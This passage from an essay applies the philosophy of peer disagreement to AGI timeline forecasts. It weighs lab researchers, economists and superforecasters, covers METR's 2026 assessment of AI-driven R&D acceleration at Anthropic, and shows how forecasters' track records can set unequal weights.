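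Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

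The groups did disagree about how to reason. Skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. If Ana trusts such arguments and Ben doesn't, each may see the other's habit as a sign of poor judgment, just as Ann's moral views affect whom she considers a good moral judge.

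But the two groups also agreed on much. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. When the researchers asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The groups were much further apart on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. This is the closest the project came to a dispute about timelines, but the question concerns AI's power as well as its ability.

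The project can't show how most forecasters would behave, because the researchers chose people who strongly disagreed. The lack of movement also doesn't show that holding firm was reasonable, because the participants may have had good neutral grounds for discounting each other or may have made the mistake that the independence principle forbids.

Ana and Ben are probably closer to another of Christensen's pairs, Dora and Esa. Dora thinks volcanoes killed the dinosaurs, and Esa thinks a meteor did. The evidence comes from geology, biology, astronomy and archaeology, and nobody could list all of it. Yet each can see that the other is intelligent, hardworking, honest and familiar with the research, and they agree that these qualities help people answer scientific questions. AI forecasters mostly agree on the value of these qualities too.

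Forecasters also learn the answers to some of their linked questions. Erdil's 2027 prediction about video games, for example, will soon prove right or wrong, whereas Ann and Beth can't expect a similar answer about souls.

Ana can therefore judge Ben on the questions they have argued about that now have answers both accept, such as what last year's models could do. She should set aside the open questions that her own forecast depends on. If she expects AGI soon because she expects a software-only singularity, Ben's doubts about one are part of the dispute. Even on Elga's version of the rule, she has to leave out her reasoning about the disputed question, and her argument for a software-only singularity is most of that reasoning.

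### Suspecting a rival of bias

Suppose you leave a music contest convinced that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, but you learn that he is Aksel's father. In this example from *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (Christensen 2014), you may largely ignore his opinion, because you are relying on a general belief about parents that doesn't depend on how you heard the two performances. *Debunking Biased Thinkers* (Ballantyne 2015) notes that people on both sides of the debate over conciliationism accept that evidence of bias can sometimes justify no longer treating a rival as a peer.

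But almost anyone can find such evidence. Christensen illustrates this with economists who disagree about the minimum wage. A liberal may discount the conservative economists because economists are well paid and may favor policies that suit the well-off. A conservative may discount the liberal economists because universities lean left and tend to hire people who fit in. In AI, Ben may point out that Ana owns shares in an AI company, and Ana may answer that Ben has spent his career arguing that today's methods are a dead end.

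Both of them could be right. But people tend to interpret evidence in ways that protect beliefs they care about, including by discrediting opponents. Christensen concludes that people probably overrate their neutral reasons for discounting opponents and should be more generous than they feel inclined to be. Ana can test herself by asking whether she would apply the same discount to an ally. If she distrusts Ben because his reputation depends on long timelines, she should also distrust people whose reputations depend on short ones.

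A reason for dismissing one person's disagreement might be plausible, but the same reason is often implausible for a group. If one friend insists that a restaurant you both know well is on a different street, you may suspect that he is joking or drunk, since you know that you are neither. If ten colleagues disagree with you and nine agree, you would have to suppose that all ten were joking or drunk and none of the nine were. Many informed people have long timelines and many have short ones, so neither side can dismiss the other this way.

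### When a rival denies that you are peers

Even if Ana judges Ben fairly and decides he is her peer, Ben may not agree that they are peers. *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* examines a puzzle of this kind, which the philosopher Thomas Mulligan raised in 2015. In the puzzle, Tom thinks Jimmy is his peer, both on a philosophical question and at judging how able each of them is. They disagree about the philosophical question, so Tom moves toward Jimmy's view. The next day, Jimmy says that he isn't Tom's intellectual equal and that Tom should ignore his opinions.

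Suppose Tom has a credence of 0.9 that Jimmy is his peer, while Jimmy has a credence of 0.1 that they are peers. On the equal weight view, Tom should move to 0.5. But then he no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer, which was his reason for listening to Jimmy on either subject. *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* argues that Tom now faces incompatible requirements under conciliationism: to give up his original view because a peer disagrees, and to return to it because Jimmy isn't a peer.

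Philosophers have offered several solutions to a similar problem: conciliationists seem bound to doubt conciliationism because so many philosophers reject it. Elga exempts conciliationism from its own advice, on the grounds that a basic method for handling evidence can't recommend abandoning itself. This doesn't help Tom, because whether Jimmy is his peer is an ordinary factual question, like whether Jimmy is sober, and Tom has to be open to evidence about it. The philosopher Aleks Knoks has replied that the puzzle arises whenever someone tells you something that implies they are unreliable, whether or not you are a conciliationist.

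A forecaster is more likely to meet a rival who claims to be the better judge. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that she and Ben are peers and a 10% chance that he is a much better judge. If they are peers, she should move to 27.5% for AGI by the end of 2029. If he is much better, she should adopt his 5%. Weighting the two possibilities gives her 0.9 × 27.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 25%.

Ben now tells her that his credence that they are peers is only 0.1, because he thinks he is a much better forecaster. If she also counts him as a peer at judging forecasters, her own credence that they are peers moves to 0.5, and her forecast becomes 0.5 × 27.5% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 16%. His remark lowers her forecast by nine percentage points, although he has said nothing new about AI.

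This calculation gives Ana a single forecast, but it doesn't solve Tom's puzzle, because Ben's case differs from Jimmy's. Tom has less reason to trust Jimmy's claim about himself if it is true, whereas Ana has more reason to trust Ben if he is right that he is better. Ana instead risks giving the most weight to whichever rival thinks least of her.

She can guard against this by asking Ben for his reasons. If he rates her poorly because she expects AGI in 2029, he is assuming his own forecast is right, and she would count the same disagreement twice if she revised her forecast again. If he says she has misread how a benchmark is scored, she can check whether he is right. Ben may also be her peer on AI but a poor judge of people. If his remark lowers her credence that they are peers only to 0.8, her forecast falls to 23%.

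### What may count for or against a rival

Ana may take into account:

- what Ben has read, built or tested, and how long he spent on the forecast
- how he did on questions that now have answers they both accept
- a mistake she can point out to him without assuming when AGI will arrive
- how well his method has worked on other problems
- money or reputation he has at stake, if she would discount an ally for the same reason
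- her sense that his view is absurd, but only as far as that sense has proved reliable in similar cases

She may not take into account:

- the date he gives, or how far it is from hers
- his rejection of the argument on which her own forecast rests
- his low opinion of her, if he bases it on her forecast
- the fact that someone else's forecast matches hers, when she is deciding whether that person is a better judge than Ben

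## Comparing what each group knows and how well it reasons

Suppose Ana works at an AI company and Ben is an economist. Ana has used models that Ben has never heard of, and Ben has spent twenty years studying how businesses adopt new machines. Both may count these facts when judging whether they are epistemic peers, because neither fact depends on when AGI will arrive.

Two people have evidential parity on a question when their evidence about it is equally good. They have cognitive parity when they are equally good at drawing conclusions from evidence. Two people can have one without the other. For example, someone with a company's private data may be bad at estimating probabilities, while an excellent forecaster may have read only newspapers. On the looser definition of a peer, good reasoning can make up for missing evidence.

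It helps to know whether two forecasters differ in their evidence or in how well they reason, because the remedies are different. If Ben lacks evidence, Ana can show it to him, unless her employer forbids it. If he reasons badly, more evidence may not help much.

### What lab researchers see

Researchers at AI companies work with models that the public hasn't seen, and these models can change what the data seem to show. Anthropic's unreleased models, for example, don't fit the view that the company made a one-time jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the latest of them raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the historical rate to about 1.9 times. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looks only at released models can still argue for the one-time jump.

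Lab researchers' skill at building AI doesn't make them good at measuring how much it helps them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped up their work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and its framing, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar complaint and suggests that a third party interview the staff instead.

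Lab researchers may also be biased toward expecting fast progress. Many own shares that will be worth more if progress is fast. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to apply for lab jobs, and people who stop expecting it are more likely to leave, so agreement inside a company partly reflects who chooses to work there. Coding is one of the jobs AI has changed most, and a programmer may assume other jobs will change as quickly.

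Insiders don't always rely on private evidence. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) used publicly available information to estimate a more than 60% chance that AI research without human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. His knowledge of what happens inside Anthropic may still have influenced his estimate, but Ben can check the published reasons and has nearly the same evidence on those.

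### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

Outsiders got an unusually close look at one company's private data in 2026, when METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

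The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speedup look larger than it is. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

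METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. With the same share, AI added about 0.24 if the pace rose only to 1.3, and about 1.6 if it rose to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

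Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are missing too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

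Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators instead of publishing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### Whether to defer, discount or wait

Ben could adopt METR's conclusion, discount it, or wait until he can see the evidence. Even if he puts off a decision, he still has a credence in the meantime. If he ignores the report until Anthropic publishes its data, he keeps his old credence, which makes sense only if METR was just as likely to report a large speed-up whether or not there was one.

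Suppose that before the report Ben gave a 20% chance that AI had raised Anthropic's pace by at least half. He thinks METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. For him, the chance of a correct report of a speed-up was 16% (0.2 × 0.8), and so was the chance of a mistaken one (0.8 × 0.2), so his credence should rise to 50%. Even if he thinks METR would report such a speed-up 40% of the time when it wasn't real, his credence should rise to 33%.

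Ben can estimate these error rates without seeing the redacted evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected much acceleration, so the result probably isn't just confirmation bias.

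There are also reasons for doubt. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR needs future access from companies and uses free tokens they provide. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR worked only from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models.

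Anthropic's motives are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast, but its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. In a document published in August, it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. So its public statement was, if anything, less dramatic than its private one. The redactions are little evidence either way, because a company would hide its best training methods whether or not AI had helped invent them.

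If Ben defers to METR, he should also adopt its doubts. If he treats "twice as fast, 80% from AI" as settled, he is more confident than the people who saw the data. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations". Its team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

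He should also trust METR's estimate of the speed-up more than its explanation of the cause, because he can partly check the speed-up himself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past progress and tested how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, a different cause from AI doing AI research. Ben has little evidence for the 80% besides METR's word.

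He can still work out what METR's conclusion implies. Cotra asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for AI to double the pace of progress. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast.

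Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labor and computing power are equally important, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labor multiple is now around ten. This roughly matches the staff polls, but that is weak support because the polls are unreliable and the calculation assumes that METR is right. On this calculation, Ben would have to believe that Anthropic's researchers now do about ten days' work in one.

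How much Ben should rely on METR also depends on what he is deciding. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued before the report came out that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Ben can accept this and still let METR's opinion raise his own credence, because only a standard has to persuade people who don't trust METR. Waiting for public proof would do the most harm if METR is right, since Anthropic could then train its next models before outsiders had seen evidence about the current ones.

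The report doesn't have to change Ben's AGI forecast much, because most of his doubt is about what happens after a superhuman AI researcher arrives, and METR's estimate is less relevant to that.

### Superforecasters and academic AI researchers

Superforecasters usually have no private evidence about AI. They know a wide range of past cases, including technologies that arrived late and political events that upset plans. They are practised at turning mixed evidence into probabilities and updating those probabilities when news arrives. They qualify as superforecasters by their accuracy on past questions, whereas lab researchers rarely have to score their forecasts.

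This selection could also mislead them. Most things change little over a few months, so a contest of short-term questions may favor people who expect little change. That expectation would make their forecasts worse if AI progress broke sharply from its past trend.

When superforecasters and AI experts consider the same evidence, they often reach similar answers. In a small METR study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), both groups estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, with and without assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. Under that assumption, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. A pilot study can't establish that the two groups reason equally well, but this one gives no sign that superforecasters would dismiss strong evidence about AI that experts would accept.

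People can make similar forecasts for quite different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. But panelists disagreed deeply in their written explanations. Some attributed the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centers to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. If Ana and a superforecaster give the same number for opposite reasons, their agreement shouldn't reassure her much.

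Academic AI researchers know the published research well, including work outside the methods that companies currently favor. They also build many of the benchmarks that other groups use to measure progress, so they are well placed to notice when a test has become too easy or when a high score doesn't carry over to real work. That skill is useful for judging METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks and relies partly on benchmarks where Anthropic's models score near the maximum. But academics generally can't see unreleased models or afford the largest experiments.

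An academic who has spent a career on a rival method has a reason to hope that today's methods will stall. Selection may also make academics more skeptical on average, because researchers who think large models will soon lead to AGI can earn far more at the companies building them. Expertise in AI also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting. In the AI Impacts survey, the wording of the questions had a large effect on the answers, which suggests that many AI researchers had no settled forecast to report.

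### Economists and the effects of AI

Economists know how slowly earlier technologies spread, and they follow data on wages, hiring and output that few AI researchers look at. They are also practised at separating a technology's effects from those of other changes happening at the same time. Karger and colleagues describe one example. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. A lab researcher who had seen only the first result might have concluded that AI was already replacing young workers.

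An economic model needs an assumption about what AI can do, and that assumption can largely determine the result. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because he judged that most of the tasks it affects are low in value or hard to automate reliably. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labor. Much of the difference between these forecasts comes from different assumptions about AI, a subject on which economists have no special authority. Economists also learn their field by studying economies where growth rarely changed much, and they may worry that forecasting 30% growth would make them look foolish to colleagues.

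Karger and colleagues separated assumptions about how fast AI will progress from assumptions about how it will affect the economy. They surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public, but had no separate group of academic AI researchers. Participants forecast economic growth, productivity, labor-force participation and wealth inequality for 2030 and 2050. They then repeated these forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave the probability of each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

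The groups gave surprisingly similar answers. The median member of every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly faster than the 1.7 to 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61.4%, so economists' modest growth forecasts didn't come from expecting AI to stall. If progress was rapid, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in labor-force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts as a whole attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

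Differences within each group were larger than differences between groups, so Ana can't infer much about Ben's forecast from the fact that he is an economist.

A hypothetical example shows how most of the disagreement among the surveyed experts could come from their views on AI's economic effects, and less of it from their views on the pace of AI progress. Suppose Carla gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 7% economic growth if it happens, while Dev gives it a 30% chance and expects 3% growth. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. Carla's overall forecast is 3.0% and Dev's is 2.3%. If Dev adopted Carla's probability of rapid progress, his forecast would fall to 2.2%, slightly further from hers. If he adopted her growth figure instead, it would rise to 3.5%. They need to discuss AI's economic effects, because evidence about the pace of AI research would do little to bring their forecasts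 together.

Economists' forecasts were close together overall but spread out under the rapid scenario. Economists may be better placed than anyone else to predict how an economy would respond to such AI, but nobody has observed this happen. In the same study, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers and only 13.7% supported a job guarantee, while the public supported both kinds of measure. People can disagree about a job guarantee because they have different values, so these answers don't show which group is the better judge of AI's effects.

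### Deciding who is a peer on which question

No group is best placed to judge every part of a timeline, so Ana and Ben may be peers on one part while one of them is clearly the better judge of another.

| Part of the timeline | Who is best placed | What they may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI research is moving | Lab researchers, and evaluators with access to their data | How much of the speed comes from AI |
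| Which technical obstacles remain | Lab researchers and academic AI researchers | Lab researchers may underrate obstacles outside coding, and academics may not know which ones the newest models have overcome |
| How soon organizations put AI to use | Economists who study adoption, and superforecasters for politics and regulation | AI that needs little help may spread faster than earlier technologies |
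| How the economy responds | Economists | Past economies may be a poor guide |

The last two rows hardly matter for predicting when an AI company will first build AGI, and Ben's training as an economist is no particular reason to treat him as Ana's peer on that question. But every row matters for predicting when economic growth will pass 5% a year, and Ben may be the better judge of the part they disagree about most.

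Suppose they are forecasting whether growth will pass 5% by 2040. Ana gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives early enough and a 75% chance that growth then passes 5%. Ben gives 20% and 10%. Leaving aside fast growth without AGI, Ana's overall forecast is 60% and Ben's is 2%. If they counted each other as peers on the whole question and averaged their forecasts, they would both say 31%. If each instead deferred completely on the part the other knows better, they would multiply Ana's 80% by Ben's 10% and both say 8%. Complete deference goes too far, since either could be wrong even in their own field, but the forecast can depend heavily on which parts of the question they count each other as peers on.

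Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the evidence from Anthropic similarly. Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends partly on whether researchers have enough computing power for experiments. Some economists hold a strong version of the view that computing power is a bottleneck: they think extra research labor makes little difference unless the supply of computing power also grows faster. Davidson thinks Anthropic's doubled pace rules out this strong version, though a bottleneck could still appear later. The argument assumes that AI's extra labor caused most of the speed-up, so an outsider who discounts METR's 80% should discount this conclusion too.

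Dividing up a question can also mislead forecasters if they have different kinds of AI in mind. If Ben is picturing a better version of today's assistants, his 10% is a forecast of the economic effects of a weaker technology, and Ana shouldn't combine it with her 80%. She can check by asking him what the AI in his forecast can do.

Ana could also divide the question in her favor, by splitting it until every important part concerns software, where she is the expert. She and Ben can guard against this by agreeing on the parts, and on who is better placed to judge each one, before either gives any numbers.

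### Peers with different styles of reasoning

Two able people with the same evidence may reason differently, even about a single part of the question. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argued in 2018 that they can still be peers. On her account, two scientists may have equal reasoning abilities but different reasoning styles, which can lead them to different conclusions. Among AI forecasters, one might start from how rarely dramatic predictions come true, and another from how AI could speed up its own development. This account allows for many more peers than the strict definition does.

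One criticism is that forecasters could use a difference in reasoning style to dismiss a disagreement. If Ben thinks Ana expects AGI in 2029 only because she trusts long theoretical arguments, he can attribute her forecast to her style and keep his own. People with different styles would then rarely be peers in the sense conciliationism requires, because each could point to a relevant difference between them.

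But we can know why two people disagree without knowing who is right. A mercury thermometer and a digital one may give different readings because they work differently, and someone who knows this still can't tell which to believe. Ben needs a reason to think his style of reasoning suits the question better, and his confidence in it isn't enough, because Ana is just as confident in hers. If people who reason as he does have been more accurate about AI in the past, he has a reason that she should accept too. If neither has such evidence, the difference in style gives neither a reason to discount the other's view.

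## Using track records to set unequal weights

Ana and Ben may never agree on whose way of reasoning suits the question better, but they can check how accurate their past forecasts were. This check satisfies the independence principle because both can accept the answers to old questions whatever they think about AGI. If one of them has a clearly better record, they are no longer peers on questions of that kind, and the better forecaster should get more than half the weight.

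### How a record becomes a weight

After an outcome, Ana multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability the forecaster had given to that outcome. She then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

Suppose she and Ben start with equal weights. A year ago she gave a 60% chance that an AI would pass some test by now, and he gave 20%. If an AI has passed, multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for her and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for him, so her weight rises to 75%. If no AI has passed, she had given that result 40% and he had given it 80%, so her weight falls to 33%. The change in weights depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, which was 3 to 1 in her favor in the first case and 2 to 1 in his favor in the second.

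Ana sets the starting weights by comparing what she and Ben each know and how well each reasons. If she had started by giving Ben 60% because he seemed better placed to judge, she would have ended up with 67% after her success instead of 75%. When there are several questions, she repeats the procedure for each one, which is the same as multiplying all the ratios together.

The rule treats each weight as the chance that a forecaster's probabilities are the right ones, which assumes that one of the two forecasters is right. Both may be wrong, so the results are rough. The rule also permanently removes all weight from a forecaster who rules out something that then happens. If Ben had given the AI no chance of passing, his weight would now be zero, and no later success could restore it.

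### Superforecasters and experts in the XPT

The XPT, the tournament that left superforecasters and experts far apart on AI risk, also included short-term questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the tournament's organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that now have answers. These questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

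Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated current trends.

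The groups' results on AI were much less even. Three of the questions were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). A fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

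| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in the experts' favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, with larger errors among the experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

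So on these questions the experts expected technology to improve faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. Ana should use the AI questions to set weights for AI forecasts, but the experts may have done better on those questions because they were optimistic about technology and optimism happened to be right about AI.

### One surprise or four

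If the four outcomes were independent, Ana could multiply the ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Their product, before rounding, is about 65, so experts who started with the same weight as superforecasters would end with more than 98% of the total.

But the outcomes were closely related. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and better models raised all four results. Anyone who underestimated that trend was likely to be wrong on every question.

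As a simplified example, suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that language models will improve very fast, and that all four results will happen if they do and none will if they don't. She therefore gives 10% to each result and 10% to all four happening together. An expert who reasons the same way but gives fast progress a 25% chance will give 25% to each result and 25% to all four. All four happened, so the expert's probability for the outcome was 2.5 times the superforecaster's. Multiplying the ratios for the four results would give 39 to 1, because it would count one disagreement four times.

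If Ana treats the four real outcomes as one shared surprise, she can use the geometric mean of their ratios instead of the product. That mean is about 2.8, which gives the experts a weight of 74%. If she thinks the four outcomes provide as much evidence as two independent ones would, the ratio is about 8 to 1 and the weight is 89%.

The choice of weights can change a forecast a lot. Suppose Ana's forecast stood for the experts' and Ben's for the superforecasters', and the weights applied directly to AGI. Their combined probability of AGI by the end of 2029 would be 27.5% with equal weights, 38% with a ratio of 2.8 to 1 in Ana's favor, and 49% with a ratio of 65 to 1.

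The smaller ratio is safer because its errors are easier to undo. If Ana wrongly treats independent outcomes as one, she gives the experts too little credit, but they can earn more on the next set of questions. If she instead wrongly treats one surprise as four, she will need four equally strong results in the other direction before the two groups have equal weight again.

### Who underestimated AI progress after 2024

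In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while AI company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic. A reader who took "within six months" from a company leader to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

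Todd had joined the LEAP panel of experts in August 2025 and scored those forecasts too.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
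| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the first two measures, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel but still predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd attributes this to two errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd treated a rise in a score from 10% to 12% as the natural continuation of a rise from 2% to 4%, when steady progress would have doubled the score again, to 20%.

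Ana can see from the comparison which way each group erred, but she can't calculate exact weights, because most of the figures are medians and the rule uses the probability each forecaster gave to the result. A forecaster whose median was three hours but who thought ten quite possible deserves more credit than one who ruled out ten. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and the finding that progress was fast supports Todd's earlier public argument that AGI might arrive by 2030. But Todd also reported several personal forecasting failures, including a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

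The largest miss was on when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI Impacts put this question to more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20.

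This survey of AI specialists was far too pessimistic, but critics of such surveys usually worry about too much optimism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a much earlier date for a harder version of the question, which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Their median on *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035 at one point, although only 17 people had taken part.

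A big surprise doesn't always change the weights. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The outcome badly surprised all three groups, but since they had given it similar probabilities, none of them should lose weight to the others. The result is more useful for comparing individuals. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, so the result favors anyone in the first quarter over anyone in the second by at least 5 to 1.

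### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario made dozens of specific predictions, which makes it easier to check than most short-timeline forecasts. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July as more data arrived, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%.

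Some predictions failed clearly. The scenario had AI solving 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company. Revenue grew faster than predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario's forecast for the largest company was $38 billion.

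Even if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace and then slowed further, the scenario would have come much closer than a forecast of 2060. It was published in April 2025 and showed AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would stretch to about 32, and the change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly by then, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

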